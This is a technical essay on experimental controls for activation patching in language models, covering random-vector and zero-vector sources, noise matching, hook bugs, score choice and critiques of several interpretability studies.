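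Selecting successful patches is a more extreme form of the same error. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* took about 65,000 patches that had already produced a correct answer and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still worked, and the paper attributes the rest of the effect to the content of the states. But the clean source scores 100% on these patches because they were selected for its success. If two sources each succeeded on 27% of patches, independently of each other, testing both only on the patches where the first succeeded would give scores of 100% and 27%.

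Across all patches, including unsuccessful ones, clean states succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and 30% in middle and late layers, or roughly 27% on average. If that average applies here, random vectors must succeed on at least 20.7% of that 27%, or about 6% of all patches. They probably succeed on no more than 20.7% of all patches, because problems that are easy to repair with one source tend to be easy with the other. The clean source's advantage would then be between 6 and 21 points, not near 79. The paper left out unsuccessful patches because noise might repair some of them by chance, but a fair comparison has to count those repairs.

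### Did the audit use new problems?

Tai's guarantee limits the total chance of a wrong label to 20%, including 5% for the select stage. It assumes that the design and audit cases don't overlap. Tai states that they don't for either puzzle combination, with 30 problems in the design set and 100 in the audit set.

The published counts do not support this. Disjoint sets of 30 and 100 need 130 qualified problems, but Tai reports 100 for each model. Perhaps the 100 are only the audit cases and the design set came from a separate scan. But Tai also writes that the audits reuse problems from the earlier qualified cohort wherever these still qualify. GSM8K had enough problems for two disjoint sets, since at the reported admission rates its 1,319 test problems would yield about 560 cases for Qwen and 330 for Llama. A published list of problem numbers would show whether the sets overlap.

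Any overlap between the design and audit cases would favour the clean source. If all 30 of Qwen's design cases were in the audit and the same 18 recovered, then only 22 of the other 70 recovered, or 31%. So overlap cannot explain why the clean source failed to beat the random one in the puzzle audits. Overlap is a bigger concern for Llama with the few-shot hijack, the one combination with a clear clean-source advantage, because Tai's statement about disjoint problems covers only the puzzle hijack.

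### Checking that the hook does what it should

An error in the patching code can make the choice of site meaningless. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for switching off single attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each layer combines the outputs $z_h$ of its 12 heads through an output projection:

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_h$$

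To remove head $h$, the code should set $z_h$ to zero before the projection. The faulty hook zeroed one twelfth of the coordinates of $o$ after the projection, which removed part of every head's contribution. Huang measured the effect of both hooks for all 144 heads on a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and the five most important heads under each hook had none in common. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, gave the same result.

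The right place for a hook depends on what the experimenter wants to patch. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches single heads before the projection. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* replaces the output of the whole attention sublayer, so a hook after the projection is correct. Tai overwrites the entire residual stream at one token, so there is no need to choose between hooking before and after the projection.

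A quick test for any patching code is to patch a state onto itself. The experimenter saves the state from the failing run and writes it back at the same site in a second failing run. The output should match that of an unpatched run token for token, given the same hardware and batch size. A difference indicates a bug, such as saving from one layer and writing to the next, confusing token positions in a padded batch, or a hook that keeps firing after step $K$.

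Self-patching would not have caught the error that Huang found, because copying the wrong coordinates onto themselves also changes nothing. Huang's code therefore includes tests that the hook zeroes all of the requested head's values and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output. A similar positive test for residual-stream patches is to write a clean state into the last layer at the last prompt token and check that the model produces the clean run's first token, since that token depends only on the patched state.

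### Choosing a score that can move

Accuracy doesn't capture every effect of an intervention. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% on the copying task, so ablating a head could affect the model's confidence a good deal without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both cases.

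Source contrasts have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the margin between the right and wrong answers was −6 in the failing run and +4 in the clean run. If a clean patch raises the margin to −1 and a random patch raises it to −5, neither repairs the answer, so the source contrast is zero even though the clean patch closes half the gap between the two runs and the random patch closes a tenth. Clipping a continuous score at 1 also brings back the ceiling, because all patches that would score above 1 then get the same score.

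The score can also change which site the experimenter selects. When Zhang and Nanda patched factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute to an answer, and an all-or-nothing score may register only the one that pushes it over the threshold. Tai nevertheless searches with the recovery rate. It would be better to search with a continuous score and audit with the recovery rate, with both fixed in advance. This is harder when the answer is a long worked solution, since the margin at the first token covers only its opening. One option is to feed the model the correct solution and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

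### Testing the selected site against other sites

Huang also tested whether the selected heads had larger effects than random ones. Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to evaluate them. On the second half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The mean drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. None of the random sets had a mean effect as large as that of the selected heads. The evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was much weaker ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a larger rerun ($p = 0.274$).

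Patching random heads controls for the site, while patching in a random vector controls for the source. A site can pass the first test and fail the second. In Qwen with the puzzle hijack, clean states repaired 60% of the design cases at layer 26 but only 13% at layer 14, so the choice of layer clearly mattered. In the audit, however, random vectors did as well as clean states at layer 26.

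## The random-source control

A random-source control repeats a clean patch with a random vector in place of the clean state. The vector can be random in many ways, and researchers have drawn different conclusions about the same network because they used different kinds of noise.

### Three ways to draw the vector

Let $h$ be a clean state with $d$ coordinates ($d$ is 4,096 in Llama3-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B), and let $z$ be a vector of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The simplest random source scales $z$ to the standard deviation of the coordinates of $h$:

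$$v_{\text{sd}} = \sigma_h z, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(h_k - \bar h)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average coordinate. Tai's "matched-std random Gaussian activation" appears to be of this type, although the name would also fit a vector with a separate standard deviation for each coordinate. A published formula would settle such questions.

Another version matches the length, or norm, of the clean state exactly:

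$$v_{\text{norm}} = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Both versions are isotropic, so they favour no direction, and in practice they hardly differ. The length of $v_{\text{sd}}$ varies by about 1% between draws, and it is noticeably less than $\lVert h \rVert$ only if the average coordinate of $h$ is far from zero.

The third version imitates real states more closely:

$$v_{\text{cov}} = \mu + A z, \qquad A A^{\top} = \Sigma$$

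Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of real states at the same layer and token position.

| Random source | Length of a real state | Unequal size of coordinates | General direction of real states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched standard deviation | nearly | no | no |
| Matched norm | exactly | no | no |
| Matched mean and covariance | on average | yes | yes |

The middle column matters because a few coordinates of the residual stream can be very large. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another for 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. If one coordinate holds 59% of a state's squared length, an isotropic random vector of the same length makes that coordinate dozens of times too small and the others about 1.6 times too large.

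The real states used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ should come from the token position that the experimenter patches. Reblitz-Richardson found Llama's giant coordinate at the tokens of the user's text, but not at the last token of the prompt. At that last token, the states varied in few directions. On prompts chosen to study refusals, the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of these directions, was 8.6 in Qwen and 10.2 in Llama. An isotropic vector has only about 10/4,096, or 0.25%, of its squared length in any ten given directions.

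The covariance-matched source needs no large matrix. With $n$ real states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and one normal draw $z_i$ for each, the experimenter can compute

$$v_{\text{cov}} = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(h_i - \mu)$$

The formula makes every draw a random blend of real states, so the sum should exclude the clean state of the problem under repair. With 100 states, all draws lie within 99 of the 4,096 dimensions, so sampling more states gives more varied noise.

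### How random vectors compare with real states

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To find the typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed state, turn the axes so that the state lies along the first one. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must be $1/d$. So the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of

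$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 with any given state, and fewer than one in a billion have a cosine beyond ±0.1. Measurements agree with the formula. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the formula gives 0.0140, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports 0.0141, measured over 320 random directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 0.02 for Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions.

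Real states, by contrast, can resemble each other even when their texts have nothing in common. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states from sentences in ten languages. It was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and at least 0.86 in five other models. For the two model families that Tai patched, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report cosines of 0.83 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.90 (Qwen2.5 7B) between different questions from the same task. These cosines compare averages of several states, and single states are probably less alike.

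Much of the resemblance comes from an offset that all states share. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, subtracted such an offset before comparing states and found an average cosine of only 0.42. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws its covariance-matched directions around zero, which suits its method because it adds them to a state that already contains the offset. Replacing the whole state with such a direction would remove the offset, so $\mu$ belongs in the formula for $v_{\text{cov}}$.

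The cosines also show that a random source of the right length makes a much larger change than a clean patch does. Two vectors of equal length $L$ are $L\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ apart. If the clean and failing states have a cosine of 0.9, the clean patch moves the state by 0.45 lengths, whereas a random vector moves it by 1.41, about three times as far. An experimenter can match the size of the move instead. If $f$ is the failing state and $u$ a random unit vector, the source is

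$$v_{\text{dist}} = f + \lVert h - f \rVert\, u$$

This version adds noise to $f$ instead of replacing it. It tests whether any perturbation of that size would repair the answer, while $v_{\text{norm}}$ tests whether any replacement would. For the claim that removing the failing state is enough to repair the answer, $v_{\text{norm}}$ is the relevant control.

### What a win and a tie mean

If clean states clearly beat isotropic vectors, then overwriting the site with just any vector of that size would not have done as well. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar control in a related method, where the experimenter adds a concept vector at one of ten positions and the model reports where. Random directions of the same strength, 200 in each of three batches, led to correct reports in 0.84% of trials for Qwen, 6.71% for Llama and none for Gemma. These rates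 were far below those for concept vectors, so the disturbance alone did not explain the correct reports.

Even if the clean state does better than an isotropic random vector, any realistic state at that layer might also have worked. The clean state may do better only because of the shared offset or the unusually large coordinates, which isotropic vectors lack. Doing better than $v_{\text{cov}}$ is stronger evidence that the effect is specific to the clean state, because $v_{\text{cov}}$ has both.

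A tie between the clean and random sources means that the content of the clean states gave no detectable advantage over noise at this site and by this score. The clean states may still carry useful information, since two sources with equal repair rates can repair different cases. For example, if each source repairs 12 of 20 cases and only 5 cases are repaired by both, each repairs 7 that the other misses.

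An all-or-nothing score can also hide a difference. Reblitz-Richardson pushed states in Llama-3.1-8B along a direction associated with harmfulness, using 100 items and two strengths, and compared it with 20 random directions of equal length. The harm direction flipped no replies, but it shifted every margin the same way, by an average of 2.1 and 2.6 at the two strengths. The random directions pulled the margins towards zero. Most items had margins close to zero initially, and at the 95th percentile of the random directions, 61% and 83% of these items flipped. Counting only flips would have made the random directions look more effective than the harm direction, when they had only erased the model's preference.

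### Turning a reasoning state into noise by degrees

The most informative published random-source control comes from *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, which patches states from step-by-step reasoning into direct-answer runs on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6% of the problems when it reasons step by step, but only 8.7% when instructed to give only the final number without showing steps, as in the direct-answer runs. After a patch, the model generates up to 400 more tokens.

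For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. That figure alone says little, because each problem had up to thousands of patches, any one of which could succeed by luck. The paper therefore took 100 problems and gradually replaced the content of the patched states with noise. For a state $h$ with direction $\hat h = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and a random unit vector $\hat u$ at right angles to it, the noisy source is

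$$\tilde h = \lVert h \rVert \left( \alpha \hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u \right)$$

The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the length never changes, and $\alpha$ is the cosine between the noisy state and the original.

| Cosine $\alpha$ | Angle from original | Squared length along original | Patches that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% | 100.0% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 56% | 82.5% |
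| 0.50 | 60° | 25% | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 6% | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 0% | 20.7% |

The success rate falls steadily as the patched states resemble the originals less, which is good evidence that the direction of these states matters. A single random vector would give only one comparison. The states are also surprisingly robust, since two thirds of the patches still work when noise replaces three quarters of the squared length. One likely reason is that isotropic noise spreads over 4,096 dimensions. If the useful content lies in ten of them, at $\alpha = 0.5$ it keeps half its original strength, while the noise within those ten dimensions has only about 4% of the length of the whole state.

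As noted earlier, the percentages cover only the roughly 65,000 patches that had already succeeded with the original state, because the paper wanted to exclude chance repairs by noise. A formula shows what this leaves out. For all $N$ patches, let $n_{10}$ be the number that succeed only with the clean state and $n_{01}$ the number that succeed only with the random vector. Patches that succeed with both cancel out, and the source contrast is

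$$D_{\text{rand}} = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{N}$$

In the experiment, $n_{10}$ is 79.3% of 65,000, or about 51,500, but the selection removes every case that could count towards $n_{01}$. The earlier estimate of the clean-source lead was 6 to 21 points, and its upper end corresponds to an $n_{01}$ of zero.

However large the lead is, it need not come from information specific to the problem. Patches that made Llama write out full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led to a bare answer. A state could therefore correct many answers just by causing the model to show its steps despite the ban, and a state from another problem might have the same effect.

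Mehrafarin and Konstas provide some evidence against that explanation. For each question in 25 tasks, they averaged the states that had repaired the answer and separately averaged the states from the same chain of reasoning that had not. They then turned the last prompt state of the direct-answer run towards one of these averages without changing its length. In Llama, the "recovering" average raised accuracy from 46% to 80%, and the "failed" average lowered it to 9%. A direction averaged over all the questions of a task left accuracy at 46%, so a general direction for the task was not enough at the layer they used.

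The two averages for a question were typically only 27° apart. In the earlier experiment, a 41° turn into isotropic noise spoiled fewer than a fifth of the successful patches. The comparison is loose, since the experiments used different layers and tasks, and the averages came from states already sorted by whether they gave the right answer. Still, it suggests that a small turn towards another real state can have a far greater effect than a large turn into noise.

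### A conclusion that depended on the noise

This problem arose in 2024 in research on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Researchers train these networks to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, but the rewritten state never quite equals the original. An early test put rewritten states into the model and compared their effect with that of isotropic random points at the same distance from the original. The rewritten states changed the model's predictions much more, and researchers came to call the errors of sparse autoencoders "pathological".

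Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic noise. They moved each state along the difference either between two real states or between two draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real states. Over about two million tokens, both kinds of noise changed the predictions more than isotropic noise did. At layer 6, the covariance-matched noise had nearly the same effect as the rewritten states, though the match was looser at some other layers. Most of the rewritten states' apparent abnormality, but not all of it, had come from comparing them with isotropic noise, which has an unusually small effect.

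Later work supports the view that isotropic noise was a poor comparison, since the errors are systematic and have little in common with random points on a sphere. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its norm, from the original state.

Covariance-matched noise is also an imperfect substitute for real states. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues moved 1,000 states step by step towards either another real state or a Gaussian draw with matched mean and covariance. The sharpest change in the model's last layer came after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for Gaussian ones. The model responds to something that means and covariances don't capture, so a clean state that outperforms $v_{\text{cov}}$ could still perform only as well as a real state from another problem.

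Lee and Heimersheim also observed that moves that subtract the original state changed the predictions more than moves that did not. Every patch removes the failing state, so a random source reproduces this part of the effect.

The GPT-2 results suggest that isotropic noise is too mild a control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that an isotropic direction leaves the region real states occupy and so might disrupt the model more than a fair control should. It therefore adds a second control using random directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Both concerns can be right, because the GPT-2 tests added noise to the original state, while a random patch replaces that state entirely. Too much disruption is therefore probably the greater risk for patching.

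A more recent experiment shows that the conclusion can still depend on the kind of noise used. Luo and colleagues tested a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes. They added it to the model's states and compared its effect, 4.23 on their scale, with the effects of 320 random directions of each of three kinds. The third kind came from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, with some pairs randomly reversed.

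| Random directions | 95th percentile of effect | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector | Real vector passes at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0% | yes |
| Within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 7.8% | yes |
| Same examples, random reversals | 4.12 | 25.3% | no |

Only four directions beat the real vector. All four came from the last group and had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector, so the strictest control had produced near-copies of the vector under test. A covariance-matched source in patching carries the same risk when states vary in only about ten directions. A tie with such a source may mean the noise contained much of the useful content, so experimenters should report the cosines between each random source and the clean states.

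### Seeds, matching rules and graded noise

Some random vectors repair more cases than others. If an experimenter uses one vector for every case, its luck enters the recovery rate, and adding cases does not remove it. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true recovery rate between vectors. With $S$ vectors, each tested on the same $n$ cases, the variance of the average recovery rate $p$ is roughly

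$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, $p$ is 45% and $n$ is 100. The standard error is about 7 points with one vector and about 5.5 with five. Drawing a new vector for every case also reduces the influence of any single vector. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this for each prompt, on the grounds that reusing vectors would underestimate the noise.

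Five seeds may be enough for a stable average. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), results from five random vectors had standard deviations of at most 0.20, for effects of around 5. Ranking the clean source among random ones takes many more draws, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ draws is $1/(B+1)$. Luo and colleagues had to correct for three kinds of noise, so 100 draws could not give a corrected p-value below 3/101, or 0.0297, and they needed at least 299 draws to reach 0.01. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used only 20 draws per comparison, so it treats its rankings as descriptive.

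The matching rule should state which quantity the experimenter matches and how closely. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) matches the size of the change a patch makes and allows a relative error of up to 0.001 after rounding. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) requires the two norms to be identical in 16-bit arithmetic. If a patch covers several tokens, the rule should apply to each one, because the total length can match even when one vector is too long and another is too short.

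Even perfectly matched lengths do not guarantee equal disturbance. Luo and colleagues measure disturbance by the KL divergence $\kappa$, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move. For a small push of size $c$ along a unit direction $v$,

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Vectors of equal length can give very different values of $\kappa$, so Luo and colleagues adjust $c$ until every direction has about the same effect on unrelated prompts. A patch that replaces the whole state has no such dial. An experimenter can instead insert the random vectors into clean runs and count how many right answers survive. If they spoil 70 of 100 clean runs, a low recovery rate in the failing runs may reflect damage to the arithmetic more than any lack of content.

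A graded control should apply the rotation formula to all qualified cases, including those that the clean state fails to repair. The series is worth running with two kinds of noise, isotropic and realistic. For realistic noise, the experimenter draws $v_{\text{cov}}$, removes its component along $h$, scales the remainder to length 1 and uses it as $\hat u$. If recovery falls much faster with realistic noise than with isotropic noise, the repair depends on directions in which real states differ from one another. If recovery stays level all the way to $\alpha = 0$ with both kinds, the repair does not depend on the direction of the clean state.

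## The zero-source control

A zero source replaces the patched state with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest control to run because it requires no random draws or matching. Interpreting the result is harder because the effect of a zero vector depends on the site, and the vector differs from a clean state in both length and direction.

### What a zero removes at different sites

Written out in full, the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the token's embedding $e_i$ plus everything the layers have added so far:

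$$h_i^{(\ell)} = e_i + \sum_{l \le \ell}\Big(m_i^{(l)} + \sum_{k} a_i^{(l,k)}\Big)$$

where $a_i^{(l,k)}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $l$. Llama3-8B has 32 heads per layer, so after its first 15 layers the sum has 496 terms: one embedding, 15 MLP outputs and 480 head outputs. Setting one head's output to zero removes one of these terms. Setting the whole state to zero removes all 496, including the identity of the token.

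After a zero patch, the layers above must rebuild a state at the patched position from the information they can access at other positions. Llama3-8B has no bias terms in its attention layers, which affects how the first layers above the patch do this.

1. Each head computes a query, the vector that it compares with the keys of the tokens to decide where to attend. A zero state gives a zero query.
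2. A zero query matches all keys equally well, so the head spreads its attention evenly. On a 200-token prompt, every token gets 0.5%.
3. The head returns a plain average of the tokens' values, and the layer adds the result to an empty stream.
4. The MLP processes this average. The next layer can compute a non-zero query from the sum and attend selectively again.

Qwen2.5 adds learned biases to its queries, keys and values, so its heads start from a fixed query instead of a zero one.

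How well a model can rebuild the state depends on how many layers remain after the patch. For the puzzle hijack, Tai patched Llama at layer 14, with 17 layers above it, but Qwen at layer 26, with only one layer above it. After a zero patch at the last layer, every token in the vocabulary gets the same logit, so the first output token is arbitrary. Zero-source recovery rates from different depths are therefore not directly comparable.

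### How normalisation changes the effect

Attention and MLP layers do not read the residual stream directly. The model first normalises it, in Llama and Qwen with a formula called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_k = \frac{\gamma_k\, x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is a learned weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling $x$ doubles the numerator and almost exactly doubles the denominator, so the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the length of the state.

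A state's length still matters relative to what later layers add. If a state has length 100 and the next layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it, the state's direction turns by 11°. If the state has length 50, the same addition turns it by 22°. If the state is zero, the addition alone determines the direction.

A zero vector therefore has a different effect from a very short clean state. Cutting a clean state to a tenth of its length barely changes the next layer's input, while a zero vector gives that layer no direction.

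Zeroing a single component also changes the normalization denominator, which rescales everything else in the stream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small, where backup heads become more important after the heads that normally supply the answer are disabled. When the denominators from the intact run were reused in the ablated run, the backup heads kept 81% of their increase in importance, so about a fifth of the apparent compensation came from rescaling.

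Rescaling can be much larger when a zero replaces one of the few very large coordinates found in some models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as "massive" if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. If one of Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072 coordinates is 1,000 times as large as each of the others, setting it to zero multiplies the others by 18 after normalisation.

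*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) first tested the effect of removing such values. Setting them to zero made one model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) infinite. Setting them to their average barely changed it, and zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models. Zeroing the values raised perplexity on one set of texts from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B but left it at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. Using averages did almost no damage in either model. The collapse in Llama therefore shows that the model depends on a large value there, but it doesn't show that the value carries information about the text.

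These giant values mostly occur at the first token and at punctuation or other tokens with little meaning. Reblitz-Richardson did not find Llama's giant coordinate at the last prompt token, so a zero patch there probably avoids this problem.

### Clean minus zero does not measure magnitude

Tai bases the "magnitude" label on $D_{\text{zero}}$, but replacing a clean state with zeros removes its direction as well as its length. Even if only the direction mattered, the clean source would outperform the zero source and the site would receive the label.

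| Comparison | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and zero | different | clean direction against none |
| Clean and norm-matched random | same | different |
| Norm-matched random and zero | different | random direction against none |
| Clean and shortened clean | different | same |

The contrast with zero splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{zero}} = (p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{rand}}) + (p_{\text{rand}} - p_{\text{zero}})$$

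Suppose the clean, random and zero sources repair 60%, 55% and 30% of cases. $D_{\text{zero}}$ is 30 points, but random vectors, which carry no content, already achieve 25 of those points over zero. If the rates are instead 60%, 30% and 30%, $D_{\text{zero}}$ is still 30 points, but a vector of normal length does no better than zero unless it has the right direction. Both patterns seem to occur in practice. Tai's puzzle audit of Qwen resembles the first and the few-shot audit of Llama resembles the second, yet both received the label "moderate magnitude".

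The gap between a norm-matched random source and a zero source comes closer to measuring the effect of magnitude, because neither source contains anything from the clean run. It is still not a pure measure, since a random vector also has an arbitrary direction, which may disrupt the next layer in ways that a zero vector does not.

There is also only one zero vector, so an experimenter cannot average out chance effects over several draws, as they can with random vectors. This matters most for patches near the top of the network with $K=1$, where zeros may produce the same first token on nearly every problem. Recovery then depends largely on whether that token happens to be a good start to an answer.

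To change length alone, an experimenter can insert a shortened clean state,

$$v = c\,h, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

with $c$ at 0.5 and 0.1, for example. Falling recovery would show that length matters when the direction is right. Given how RMSNorm works, the likely reason would be that later layers, still drawing on the failing prompt, now outweigh the clean state. A second series with random vectors cut to the same lengths would show how much of the effect occurs without clean content.

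### Zeros in a working run and in a failing run

Zero ablation, which inserts zeros into a working run, complements the zero-source control. Together the two tests have four possible outcomes, which support different conclusions.

| | Correct answer after the zero | Wrong answer after the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Working run | The rest of the model can manage without this state | The model needs something at this site, or the zero disrupted later layers |
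| Failing run | Removing the failing state was enough, given everything else in the run | Removal was not enough, or the zero disrupted later layers |

Wrong answers are ambiguous in both rows. Correct answers are easier to interpret because a badly disrupted model rarely gets arithmetic right, though in some repaired cases the model's original choice will have been so close that almost any disturbance would flip it.

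Running both tests at the same site reduces the ambiguity. Suppose zeros spoil 10 of 100 working runs and repair 5 of 100 failing ones. The zeros do little damage to the arithmetic, so the low recovery suggests that the hijack reaches the answer through other tokens. If zeros spoil 80 of the 100 working runs, the same 5% recovery is very weak evidence about the hijack.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) is an example of how easily zeroing heads can mislead. It disabled 5 to 10 attention heads at a time in models trained to reason step by step, and treated lower benchmark scores as strong causal evidence that the heads matter for reasoning. One benchmark was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

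| Heads set to zero | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| "Reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 53.3% |
| Heads from the base model | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Heads selected on trivia questions | 0.0% | 50.0% |

In the smaller model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score by one problem out of 30. Zeroing the trivia heads lowered it to zero on this benchmark and three others, more likely because it broke the model in general than because those heads do mathematics. In the larger model, all three ablations raised the score by three or four problems. The answers were sampled randomly, so differences of this size could be chance. If the gains are real, they resemble recovery from a zero source, and they occurred whichever group of heads Park and colleagues removed.

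*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) combines removal and recovery in models that have several parallel residual streams. It sets two streams to zero, restores one from the saved run and measures how much of the change in the output disappears. If restoring either one alone recovers the output, the two are redundant. The zeros cause the failure, so a successful rescue shows that the restored stream can make up for the missing one, but not that it could correct a wrong answer caused by a misleading riddle.

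### Deleting information and supplying misleading values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing supplies misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training.

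Suppose a component outputs 5 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones. Zero is far outside its normal range, so later layers could respond unpredictably. The average, 6, is close to both values and favours neither. A value taken from another sentence is realistic but may be wrong for the current one.

Let $A(x)$ be the component's value on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ the model's output when an experimenter sets that value to $a$. The four main methods insert the following values:

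| Method | Inserted value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | the average of $A(X')$ over the inputs of the task |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ for another input $X'$ drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage |

The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output moves from that of the intact model $M(X)$. Li and Janson start from the mean and search for $a^*$ by gradient descent.

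None of the four values depends on the current input, so all four methods delete the same information. Any difference in damage between them must come from spoofing. It is also easy to prove that no method of this kind does less damage than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the expected damage from inserting $a$ on every input. If a method draws its value $V$ independently of the input, its expected damage is an average of $g$, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

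$$\mathbb{E}_V\,[g(V)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary sentences. They also ran counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
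|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing it came from the misleading value and at most 11% from lost information. Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction, so its low figures alone do not prove that it ranks components correctly. Its close agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, although the counterfactual value still carries some information about the sentence.

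In a failing run, the experimenter wants deletion because the deleted state may be causing the error. Spoofing mostly hinders the repair. The zero source therefore probably underestimates how many answers removal alone could repair, and $D_{\text{zero}}$ overestimates how much the clean content contributed. The size of this bias in failing runs is unknown because Li and Janson measured damage to working runs.

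Optimal ablation also suggests a stricter control for patching. The experimenter uses a separate set of failing cases to find the single vector that most increases the probability of the correct solution, then patches it into every audit case. If clean states still do better, they must contribute something that varies between problems. A tie would be less informative about the effect of removing the original state, because the vector may carry useful general content, such as a tendency to start with a worked solution.

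### Does the choice between zero and mean change the conclusion?

Zeroing a token can overstate how much a model depends on its content. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied image models that divide a picture into patches, with one token for each patch. The models also have a CLS token, which summarises the picture, and four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of it. Zeroing the registers after every block of DINOv3 reduced its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, which makes the registers look indispensable.

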